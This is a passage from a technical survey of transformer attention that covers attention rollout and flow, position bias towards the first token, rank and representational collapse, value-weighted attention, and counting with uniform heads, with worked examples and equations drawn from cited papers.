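Two choices in the procedure limit what these graphs can show about integration. The researchers wanted to compare models without using any particular text or image, so they computed attention from position information alone. (Models with rotary position encoding have no separate position vectors, so the researchers used vectors from GPT-2 or a vision transformer.) The resulting graphs show which positions a head prefers but not how it responds to content. The researchers also rescaled each map's non-zero weights to range from almost 0 to almost 1. This makes a map with nearly equal weights look as varied as one with strong preferences, which removes the distinction between flat and selective attention.

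The five measures also overlap considerably. Clustering, path length and efficiency correlated with one another at more than 0.7 in absolute value across the heads. Across 30 vision models, similarity to the brain networks correlated only weakly with ImageNet accuracy ($r = 0.266$, $p = 0.156$), and the sample was too small to say whether any relationship exists. Chen and colleagues caution that two networks can have identical scores on all these measures and perform completely different computations.

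## Attention rollout, rank collapse and repeated mixing across layers

The graphs in the previous section describe one layer at a time, but a language model has dozens of layers. When a token attends to its neighbour in layer 2, it also receives whatever that neighbour gathered in layer 1. Information can therefore travel between two tokens that no head links directly. To capture these routes, researchers multiply the attention maps of successive layers. The product soon connects each token to almost everything it may attend to, largely regardless of where individual heads attend, and the same repeated averaging can make token representations hard to tell apart.

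### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout. It averages the heads of each layer $l$ into one map $A^{(l)}$, averages that map with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results over all $L$ layers:

$$R = \tilde A^{(L)}\,\tilde A^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(l)}\right)$$

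The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which a token keeps its own content. The entry $R_{ij}$ is a sum over all routes from token $i$ in the top layer to token $j$ in the input, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Every row of $R$ sums to 1, so $R$ looks like a single attention map for the whole model.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model without a causal mask, trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these importance scores had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. But raw attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69, nearly as high as rollout,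 which multiplied the attention maps of all six layers. In a version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

Rollout also doesn't account for how one layer's output shapes the next layer's attention. Suppose layer 1 contains only the previous-token head from the eight-token example and layer 2 only the content-selecting head. Together they find "Sally" and "Mary" as possible continuations for the last "Aunt". Rollout gives the last "Aunt" a weight of 0.25 on itself, 0.25 on the comma before it, and 0.125 on each of "Sally", "Mary" and the two earlier "Aunts", so the comma gets twice as much weight as either name. The previous-token head matters here mainly because its output determines where the second head attends, but rollout treats everything the first head moves as content passed to the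 output.

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's alternative to rollout, treats attention weights as capacities. It computes the largest total flow that can pass from a token in the top layer to a given input token, with each route limited by its smallest weight. Flow reached a correlation of 0.70 by the third layer, where rollout had 0.51, but the two were level by the sixth. Flow is much slower to compute, because computation time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. It can also fail to distinguish between input tokens when attention is uniform. For eight tokens without a mask, four uniform layers are enough to raise the flow from every token to every input token to 1, the highest possible value.

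### What multiplication does on its own

Let $U$ be the uniform map without a mask, in which all entries are $1/N$. Averaging an average changes nothing, so $U^2 = U$, and the rollout of $L$ uniform layers is

$$R = 2^{-L} I + \left(1 - 2^{-L}\right) U$$

After six layers, each of eight tokens has a rollout weight of 0.139 on itself and 0.123 on every other token. The graph is fully connected and its weights are nearly equal, although no layer's attention favored any token.

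The factor $2^{-L}$ appears whenever all the tokens in a layer attend in the same way, whether evenly or to a single sink. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measures how far the rows of $R$ converge with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the total absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows. The coefficient is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely separate sources and 0 if all rows are identical. Its transformers predicted people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 for models with 3 layers and 0.0000015 for models with 20. The factor $2^{-L}$ alone would give 0.125 and 0.00000095, so most of the decline follows from the way rollout represents the residual connection.

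The models' accuracy barely changed with depth. They explained about 69 percent of the variation in age with either 3 or 20 layers, so a model can work just as well when its rollout rows are nearly identical. These models average all tokens before making a prediction, so keeping the tokens distinct may matter little. The shared row was less even in trained models than in untrained ones. Its six highest-ranked measurements overlapped by 50 to 78 percent on average with those of a gradient-based method, but the two rankings were almost uncorrelated over all 72 measurements.

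With a causal mask, the common row eventually has nearly all its weight on token one, because a route through the layers can only stay at the same token or move to an earlier one, so it cannot leave token one. The table shows the eighth token's rollout weight on token one when every layer repeats the same reference pattern.

| Layers | Uniform attention | Perfect sink | Previous-token head | Content-selecting head |
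|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

After 24 layers, rollout no longer distinguishes the four patterns, even though only one of them favours token one at every position and uniform attention favours no token. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would be biased towards initial tokens in a model with a causal mask, and recommended first correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. At the least, one should compare a causal model's rollout with that of uniform causal attention at the same length and depth.

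### Explaining the bias towards the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift is general. They treat the mask as a directed graph and call a token a centre node if every other token can reach it, directly or through intermediate tokens. Under the causal mask, token one is the only centre node. They consider a single head per layer without residual connections or feed-forward layers, and assume that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds. The product of the attention maps then converges exponentially with depth to a map with all its weight on token one. The proof relies on softmax never setting a permitted weight to exactly zero, so no link in the graph disappears.

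The same happens, but more slowly, if each token can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. If all tokens can see a prefix of several tokens, the weight ends up spread over that prefix. Wu and colleagues point out that Gu and colleagues had found attention sinks in the same places, on the first token of the whole text with windowed attention and on all prefix tokens with a shared prefix.

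In the 2025 Gladia Research Group blog post *Attention sinks from the graph perspective*, Francesco Pappone argues that the drift in the products may help explain why sinks form within individual maps. The argument needs a further step, because repeated uniform attention produces the same drift without a sink in any single map. The post also calls the causal map nilpotent, meaning that multiplying it by itself repeatedly eventually gives zero. A causal map is nilpotent only if no token attends to itself, but the first token always does.

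Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the drift. Suppose a head subtracts $m$ from the score for each token of distance. In one layer, the weight on a token $x$ positions back falls roughly like $e^{-mx}$. But the number of routes that lead $x$ positions back grows with depth, and after $t$ layers the total is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

which peaks at about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. With $m = 0.5$ and 24 layers, the peak is about 37 tokens back, although each layer on its own favours the nearest tokens.

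Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight and report its label. Deeper networks favoured earlier items even when the correct item was equally likely to be in any position during training, whichever position encoding they used. Architecture alone therefore explained this preference in these experiments. The "lost in the middle" pattern, in which a model uses the beginning and end of a text better than the middle, appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last items.

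*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) nevertheless derives a U-shape from architecture alone by including the residual connection. If attention contributes a share $α$ of each layer's result, the last token keeps a share $(1-α)^H$ of its own content unmixed after $H$ layers. This produces a spike at the end of the text, in addition to the drift towards the beginning. The spike is much more visible when $α$ is small. For 24 layers, the unmixed share is about 0.36 if $α$ is 1/24 but only 0.00000006 if $α$ is 1/2, the value rollout assumes.

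A fixed residual share of one half therefore looks like a poor assumption for deep models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) lets the share vary by layer and compares the resulting rollout with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. On average, the discrepancy between the two was about 85 percent lower than with a fixed residual share or with none. The paper also shows that the drift to the first token may remain incomplete even at infinite depth, depending on how much attention mixing accumulates over the layers.

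Rollout has other problems in causal models. *AtMan* (2023) compared it with a method that manipulates attention and observes the effect on the output. At locating relevant parts of an image, rollout had a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for the other method. On questions about a text, rollout scored 23.1 and the other method 73.7. For images, the most visible errors were at the last two patches, so drift towards the first token cannot fully explain rollout's errors. Rollout also ignores which answer the model gives.

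### Fast mixing and clear signals

*What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025) proposes two measures of how well a pattern of links delivers information to the last token, whose vector a language model uses to predict the next token. Mixing time is the number of steps after which a random walk along the links has very probably reached the last token, whichever token it started from. Fidelity is the strongest signal that the last token ever receives from a given token, and a graph's score is the lowest fidelity among its tokens.

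A token's signal can strengthen and then fade across layers. Under uniform causal attention without a residual connection, the eighth token's weight on token 2 rises from 0.125 after one layer to 0.217 after three, then falls to 0.170 after four as the average shifts further towards token 1. Using an automated search, the researchers found sparser graphs that still mix quickly and have higher fidelity than a fully connected graph.

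Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025), in *Beyond Parallelism*, applied both measures to layers with several heads. If one head passes information only from token 1 to token 2, and another only from token 2 to token 3, neither alone can bring token 1's content to token 3, but together they can do so over successive layers. This agrees with the earlier observation that disconnected heads can form a connected layer. In another example, both heads can already reach the last token, and combining them raises the lowest fidelity from 0.375 to 0.5. But one of those heads passes information from the second token back to the first, which a causal mask forbids, so the example does not apply to language models. The benefit for mixing time is less clear, because the paper's bound for combined heads is never better than the bound for the fastest head alone.

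*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* gives products of attention weights a more precise meaning. Barbero and colleagues ask how strongly a small change to input token $i$ can affect token $j$ in the last layer. They prove that the effect is at most a constant multiplied by a sum over all routes, much like the sum in rollout:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \ \prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar α^{(l)}$$

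Here $\bar α^{(l)}$ is the weight of the route's link in layer $l$, added over all heads, with an extra term for the residual connection when the route stays at the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. A small sum therefore limits influence, but influence can be small even when the sum is large. The bound also leaves out how changing a token alters the attention weights, which is how the previous-token head affects the content-selecting head in the example above.

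### Attention Graphs

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) multiplied attention maps across layers to study graph transformers in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*. The tokens in these models are the nodes of an existing network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and the models classify each node. An Attention Graph averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does, but leaves out the identity matrix.

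The researchers compared four designs on seven datasets. Some let nodes attend only to their neighbours in the network, while others allowed attention between all nodes. When attention was unrestricted, the learned Attention Graph tended not to resemble the original network. On datasets where linked nodes often belong to different classes, designs with similar accuracy had quite different Attention Graphs.

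The models had only one or two layers, so repeated mixing could do little damage. Leaving out the identity matters more. With residual connections, and ignoring value vectors and feed-forward layers, two layers give

$$(I + A^{(2)})(I + A^{(1)}) = I + A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$$

and an Attention Graph keeps only the last term. It omits what a node retains and what it receives in a single step. The researchers also observed that a few nodes seemed to influence predictions across the whole network, but attention sinks would look the same in such a graph.

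### Rank collapse

The products so far show where attention weight goes, but repeated averaging also changes the token vectors. In a uniform layer without a mask or a residual connection, every token receives the same average of value vectors, so all tokens become identical after one layer. A perfect sink has the same effect. Row entropy is at its maximum for uniform attention and 0 for a perfect sink, so we can't tell from row entropy whether a layer erases the differences between tokens.

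With a residual connection, the result depends on the value vectors. Suppose the value and output matrices together leave vectors unchanged. A uniform layer without a mask then turns each token $x_i$ into $x_i + \bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average of all tokens. The average doubles while the differences between tokens stay the same, so the ratio of the differences to the average halves in each layer. After 24 layers, this ratio is about 17 million times smaller. If the matrices instead reverse the sign of each vector, the same uniform weights give $x_i - \bar x$, which removes the average and leaves only how each token differs from it.

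Rank collapse is the convergence of all token vectors towards a single vector. (A table with identical rows has rank 1, hence the name.) Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that it can happen extremely fast in networks that consist only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Let $\operatorname{res}(X)$ be what remains of the token vectors after subtracting the single vector that fits them all best. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the size of this remainder satisfies

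$$\lVert \operatorname{res}(X^{(L)}) \rVert \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, \lVert \operatorname{res}(X^{(0)}) \rVert^{3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4βH}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $β$ limits the size of the weight matrices. Because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth, the researchers call the convergence doubly exponential. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. It guarantees collapse only if $\sqrt{c}$ times the starting value is below 1. In their experiments, collapse was far more widespread than that condition suggests.

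The power of three arises because the attention weights also change as tokens become more alike. When the differences between tokens are of size $r$, the part of the scores that makes one row of the attention map differ from another is of size $r^2$. Multiplying this by the differences of size $r$ among the vectors being averaged leaves new differences of size $r^3$. Similar tokens also have similar keys, so each row becomes nearly uniform unless position information keeps its scores apart. Nearly uniform attention in a deep layer can therefore result from tokens that have already become alike. Abnar and Zuidema found nearly uniform attention in the upper layers of their model and suggested that it arose because the vectors there may all carry similar information.

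### Rank collapse in full models

Dong and colleagues stress that the theorem does not describe an ordinary transformer. With residual connections, some routes bypass most or all of the attention layers, and there are infinitely many choices of weights for which the differences between token representations never shrink. Feed-forward layers can also slow the collapse. They tested BERT and two related models, Albert and XLNet, with and without residual connections on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed quickly without the connections. Feed-forward layers did not seem to prevent this, but they had been trained with residual connections, so removing the connections gave them inputs unlike any in their training.

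Dong and colleagues also trained small models on three tasks, such as sorting letters, and then made predictions using only routes of a given length. Predictions from routes through one attention layer were fairly accurate, while those from longer routes were little better than guessing. They concluded that transformers behave like collections of shallow networks. However, the test counts only the layers that pass content along a route, so a computation that needs depth can still use short routes. In the two-layer example with "Aunt" and "Sally", the name passes through a single head, so the route has length one even though that head depends on the layer below.

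*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) later extended the analysis to causal masks. It showed that attention without residual connections or feed-forward layers still collapses exponentially if all the other tokens can attend to at least one common token, directly or through intermediate tokens. If every permitted weight is at least $ε$, the differences between tokens shrink at least as fast as $(1-ε^r)^{t/r}$ after $t$ layers, where the radius $r$ is the number of steps from the most distant token to the common one. Uniform attention has the largest possible $ε$ and therefore the fastest guaranteed collapse. Attention within a local window has a larger radius, so its guaranteed collapse is slower. The formula gives only an upper bound on the differences. For eight tokens under uniform causal attention, the bound falls by an eighth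 per layer, while the actual differences eventually halve with each layer.

The two papers disagree about whether layer normalisation, which rescales token vectors between layers, can prevent rank collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it cannot. The 2024 paper found that collapse still occurs with some value matrices, but that with others the tokens can settle into configurations of any rank from one to full. This proof that such matrices exist doesn't show that trained models use them.

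Evidence suggests that residual connections can prevent full rank collapse. In a simulation with 32 tokens and six layers, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) found that the rank remained stable with residual connections and fell to 1 without them. *Transforming Rank* (2026) studied networks before training and found that the placement of normalisation layers affects rank because it changes the balance between the residual connection and the rest of the layer. Feed-forward layers also help preserve rank by expanding each vector into a larger space before the non-linear step, so that enough independent directions survive it. The amount of rank preserved from input to output predicted which networks could learn to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset.

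### Representational collapse

A model can keep its tokens apart overall and still lose the difference between two of them. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) traced failures of language models at simple copying and counting to such a loss, which it calls representational collapse. Take a text that ends with the same token twice, and let the part before it grow. Representational collapse means that the vectors of the last two tokens become almost identical:

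$$\left\lVert v_n^{(L)} - v_{n-1}^{(L)} \right\rVert < Δ$$

Rank collapse affects all tokens as the model gets deeper, while representational collapse affects only the last two tokens as the text gets longer. Barbero and colleagues proved that the first implies the second. If the whole matrix of token vectors is within $Δ/2$ of its average, then the last two vectors are within $Δ$ of each other, because each is within $Δ/2$ of the same average. The converse is false because two tokens can be almost identical while all the others remain distinct. They add that rank collapse proper occurs mainly in linear systems, whereas representational collapse also occurs in non-linear ones. They see both as results of too much mixing, which attention sinks can slow down.

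The residual connection, which protects so well against rank collapse, gives no such protection here. Let $x$ be the vector of the repeated token and $\bar x_{n-1}$ the average of the first $n-1$ tokens. After one uniform causal layer that leaves value vectors unchanged, the last two tokens differ by

$$(x + \bar x_n) - (x + \bar x_{n-1}) = \frac{x - \bar x_{n-1}}{n}$$

The residual connection adds the same $x$ to both, so it cancels. The difference is inversely proportional to the length of the text, and 16-bit number formats with about three significant digits can round it away after a few hundred tokens. A previous-token head in the same position adds $x$ to the last token and the vector of the token before the pair to the other, so their difference does not depend on the length of the text. The uniform head draws on every token in the text but barely preserves whether the last one appeared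 once or twice, while the previous-token head preserves this distinction with a single link per token.

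## What the weights carry, and when uniform attention computes something useful

An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors. Depending on those vectors, a heavily attended token can have almost no effect on the output, and a uniform row of weights can be useful, for example for counting.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ to a head's output, where $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ is its transformed value vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of this contribution, $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. A token with weight 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with weight 0.05 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.2, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more.

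Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 text samples from Wikipedia. Vector lengths varied less than in this example, with a standard deviation that was 22 percent of the mean in the average head. BERT's heads give a lot of attention to the separator token that follows each passage, and *What Does BERT Look At?* had suggested that they do so when they have nothing to retrieve. The researchers found that the separator contributed little despite its large weights, because its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

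In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. Common words therefore received about as much attention as rare ones but contributed less to the output, a difference that attention maps do not show.

Researchers still use the measure. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) multiplies each column of the attention map by the length of that token's vector, then compares the result with raw attention as input to a detector of false statements. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) averages the weighted values over all attending tokens to compare how much each head and each input token matters overall.

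Length alone ignores direction, however, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token's vector points along the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, A_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

These contribution weights add up to 1, and a token's contribution weight is negative when its vector points against the output. Suppose the two vectors in the example above point in opposite directions and the rest of the attention goes to vectors of negligible length. The output then has length 0.12, and the contribution weights are −0.67 for the heavily attended token and 1.67 for the other.

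To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. Including vector length improved the ranking, and including direction improved it most. They exempted sink tokens, whose removal would have particularly disadvantaged the other measures. The test still favours contribution weights somewhat, since zeroing a value vector removes the quantity they measure.

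They also examined which factors account for the differences between contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B, using the combined output of all heads in a layer as $o_i$. The table shows the share of the variation that each product of factors explains.

| Factors | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Attention weight × vector length | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight × direction | 61% | 83% |
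| Vector length × direction | 73% | 2% |

For tokens other than the first, the attention weight accounts for less than half of the variation in a token's contribution, and direction explains more of the remainder than length does. For the first token, which is usually a sink, the attention weight is almost no help in predicting the contribution.

### Different weights with the same output

Very different attention maps can also produce the same output, depending on the value vectors. Suppose each value vector has only one entry, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights give an output of 2. So does putting all the weight on the second token, or half on the first and half on the third. The row entropies are 1.58, 0 and 1 bits, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

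Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this ambiguity arises whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. With $n$ tokens and $d_v$ entries, a row of weights can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions while still summing to 1 and producing the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a 128-token text leaves at least 63 such directions. With 128-entry value vectors and 4,096 visible tokens, there are at least 3,967.

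How much the weights can change depends on the row, because no weight can fall below zero. If one token has nearly all the weight, the other weights can barely decrease. The weights in a flat row can change much more, so the ambiguity is greatest for the broad attention that might suggest integration.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. What remains is the effective attention:

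$$A^{\perp} = A - \operatorname{Proj}_{\mathcal N}(A), \qquad \mathcal N = \Big\{a : \sum_j a_j f(x_j) = 0\Big\}$$

In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts became longer. Raw attention to the separator peaked in the middle layers, but effective attention did not. This agrees with the finding, reached by a quite different method, that the separator contributes little.

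However, effective attention does not show where a head attended. In the three-token example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. The third token has the largest value even when its attention weight is zero. Two rows of weights with the same output always have the same effective attention, so the measure describes the output in terms of the tokens but does not record which weights produced it. Its entries can also be negative and need not sum to 1.

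*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that alternative weights count only if the head's own queries and keys could produce them. Queries usually have as few entries as value vectors, so this should exclude most alternatives in a long text. The ambiguity also applies only to a given input. If the second token's value changes from 2 to 5, the three sets of weights give different outputs of 3, 5 and 2.

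### What averaging does to value vectors

If a uniform head averages $n$ value vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, the result has length $1/\sqrt n$. Randomly chosen vectors with many entries come close to this. For unequal weights, the length is

$$\lVert o_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j A_{ij}^2}$$

which is 1 divided by the square root of the effective number of tokens, if one calculates that number with Rényi entropy of order 2. For unrelated vectors of equal length, this entropy therefore determines how large the head's output is.

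Anything the vectors have in common survives averaging at full strength. If every pair has a cosine similarity of $ρ$, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for identical directions, the average has length

$$\lVert o_i \rVert = \sqrt{ρ + \frac{1-ρ}{n}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found a typical similarity of about 0.2 between the value vectors of tokens other than the first. The table compares this case with unrelated vectors.

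| Tokens averaged | Length if unrelated | Length if $ρ = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

At 1,000 tokens, the common part has a length of 0.45, and the parts that differ between tokens add up to a vector of length 0.03. In a long text, a uniform head mostly returns what the tokens share, which might be the text's language or subject. This can be useful to later layers, but it contains little information about any particular token.

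### Counting with equal weights

Averages become more informative when the value vectors mark one kind of token. Suppose the value matrix of a uniform head in the eight-token example assigns 1 to "Aunt" and 0 to every other token. Three of the eight tokens are "Aunt", so the head's output at the last position is 3/8. Because the attention weights are equal, only the value matrix distinguishes "Aunt" from the other tokens.

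Value-weighted analysis reveals this selection. Multiplying each weight by its value leaves only the three "Aunts", and the entropy of the rescaled row falls from 3 bits to 1.58 bits. The entropy would stay at 3 bits if a uniform head gave every token the same value.

The same head can take a majority vote between two kinds of token if one has the value +1 and the other −1, because the average is positive when the first kind is more common. Theories that let each head read only one token, an assumption known as hard attention, cannot account for this. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, showed that the limitation disappears if a head averages over all tokens that tie for the highest score. In a uniform head, every token ties. The survey *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes the study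 of models restricted to uniform layers as a promising direction.

Equal weights can even contribute to a result that depends jointly on every token. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that decides whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A classification token precedes the string, giving $n$ tokens in total, of which $k$ are 1s. The model works in three steps:

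1. A head whose query and key matrices are zero gives every token the same weight. It returns $k/n$, the share of 1s, and $1/n$, the share of the classification token.
2. At each position $i$, a feed-forward network compares $k/n$ with the position $i/n$. It writes a mark at position $k$ and nothing elsewhere.
3. Two heads in the next layer look for the mark. One favours odd positions and the other even positions, so the difference between their outputs shows whether $k$ is odd.

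For a string with three 1s, the mark falls on position 3, which is odd. Chiang and Cholak checked the construction on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors. The uniform head gathers the information, and the feed-forward network computes the interaction between the bits.

A programming language called C-RASP generalises the idea. A program can move information between positions only by counting how many tokens so far meet a condition $B$:

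$$C(i) = \#\{\,j \le i : B(j)\,\}$$

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) translates C-RASP programs into transformers with softmax attention. Each count becomes a uniform head that returns the count as a fraction of the positions it attends to. A causal transformer can therefore compute anything a C-RASP program can.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP and six other theories with what small transformers learn. The transformers learned to take majorities, even on inputs longer than those in training, as C-RASP predicts and hard-attention theories do not. But they also learned a task that C-RASP predicts to be hard, repeatedly looking up what followed an earlier copy of a token. The researchers proved that a C-RASP program for a retrieval task of this general kind must be exponentially large, whereas ordinary attention solves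 the task efficiently. Uniform heads are good at counting, but finding a particular item requires weights that depend on content.

### Turning shares into counts

A uniform head returns a token's share of the sequence, and different counts can give the same share. *Transformers need glasses!* gives the example of the strings 10 and 1100, which a transformer without position information or a causal mask cannot tell apart. A token that appears exactly once makes it possible, in principle, to recover the count. In the eight-token example, the start marker's share is 1/8, and dividing 3/8 by 1/8 gives the count, 3.

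But division is difficult for the rest of the network. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) analyses a design in which a token attends only to copies of itself and the feed-forward network then inverts the resulting share. The feed-forward network's width must grow in proportion to the context length.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, studied the difficulty in a single head that counts the spaces in a text of up to $L$ characters. A boundary token at the end attends to the text and to itself. If it gives itself $γ$ times the weight of one space, $n$ spaces together receive a share of

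$$\frac{n}{n+γ}$$

when there are no other characters. With $γ = 1$, going from 10 to 11 spaces raises the share by 0.0076, but going from 100 to 101 raises it by only 0.0001. A linear readout needs roughly equal steps to give the right count after rounding. The head can provide them if $γ$ is about $L^2$, because all the shares then stay small and grow almost in proportion to $n$.

The readout must magnify these small shares by the same factor, $L^2$. Two vectors can split this magnification, so each needs a length that grows like $L$. Layer normalisation after attention reduces the required magnification to $L^{3/2}$. With a learned scale, two vectors can again split it, and each needs to grow only like $L^{3/4}$. Without softmax, each space would add the same amount to the output, and no vector would need to grow. These results concern which weights would work, and training may not find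 those weights.

With $L = 1{,}000$ and $γ = L^2$, even 1,000 spaces together receive only 0.1 percent of the attention, and the boundary token receives the rest. In an attention map, a head that counts this way would therefore look almost exactly like a head that ignores the text.

### Averaging and counting in trained models

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes heads in a trained language model that work in a related way to help track how many characters have passed since the last line break. In a simplified version, a head starts with all its attention on the line break and moves a fixed share $α$ to each token that follows. After $j$ tokens, the line break has $1 - αj$ left, so the balance between the line break and the other tokens encodes the count. If $α$ is 0.03, seven tokens leave 0.79 on the line break and 0.03 on each of the others. This row is nearly the same as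 the one in the entropy section's example of flat attention behind a sink.

The actual heads are less regular. One first-layer head keeps its attention on the line break for about four tokens, then spreads it over the previous four to eight tokens. Most heads also favour longer tokens, which makes sense if the model is counting characters. Each head covers only part of the range, and the model combines several.

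Some evidence also comes from GPT-2 small. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) broke each head's output into features and looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. In a counting rule, one kind of token promotes the feature and another suppresses it, so the outcome depends on which is more frequent, which is close to a majority vote. The researchers found such rules as early as the first layer but isolated only a few examples, so it is unclear how common these rules are.

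Broad averaging may also be useful for BERT's classification token. During training, the model uses this token to judge whether one passage follows another, which requires information about the whole input. *What Does BERT Look At?* reports that the token's attention in the last layer has about the same entropy as equal attention to 49 tokens. Aggregation is a plausible explanation, but the entropy alone cannot confirm it.

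### How little one token can change an average

If one of $n$ tokens changes, a uniform head's output moves by $1/n$ of the change in that token's value vector. One more "Aunt" among 1,000 tokens raises the share from, say, 0.375 to 0.376. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a similar limit for whole transformers with softmax attention. Changing any one input token except the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$.

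The limit still holds after several layers. Bounded scores keep every attention weight below a constant divided by $n$, so in the first layer the changed token alters every other token by an amount on the order of $1/n$. The next layer averages these changes, and their average is still on the order of $1/n$.

A model can respond correctly to such a small change, but with little confidence. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, when the number of tokens $n$ is even, the final answer depends on a quantity smaller than $2/n^2$. With 1,000 tokens, the model's probability of accepting a string with an odd number of 1s is at most 0.5000005. Layer normalisation can repair this by rescaling even a tiny difference to a fixed size. However, practical versions add a small constant to avoid division by zero, so the confidence still falls as strings get longer.

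Numerical precision also limits uniform attention. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that with a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long text, because very small weights round to zero. According to the paper, ordinary precision is sufficient at practical lengths. But differences between averages can disappear at much shorter lengths, as in representational collapse.

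When the answer depends on one identifiable token, as in deciding whether a string starts with a 1, a head can avoid the $1/n$ limit by attending to that token more strongly. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on short strings could have trouble with longer ones, and that multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ solved the problem. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) points out that transformers generally learn this task well, so the theoretical limit understates what they can do.

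Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd is harder because every bit matters, so the weights cannot single out one important bit. Although a correct transformer exists, Chiang and Cholak could not get one to learn the task. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* attributes such failures to training, since tiny changes to the parameters of a correct solution produce a very different function on long inputs. Experiments by Altabaa and colleagues support this, since their transformers failed even on the training strings.

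An attention head with uniform weights therefore cannot use them to select tokens, but it can still combine information usefully. Uniform attention suits questions about proportions, such as which of two words is more common, where a single token rarely changes the answer. When the answer depends on one token among thousands, an equal average preserves too little of that token's information to be reliable.

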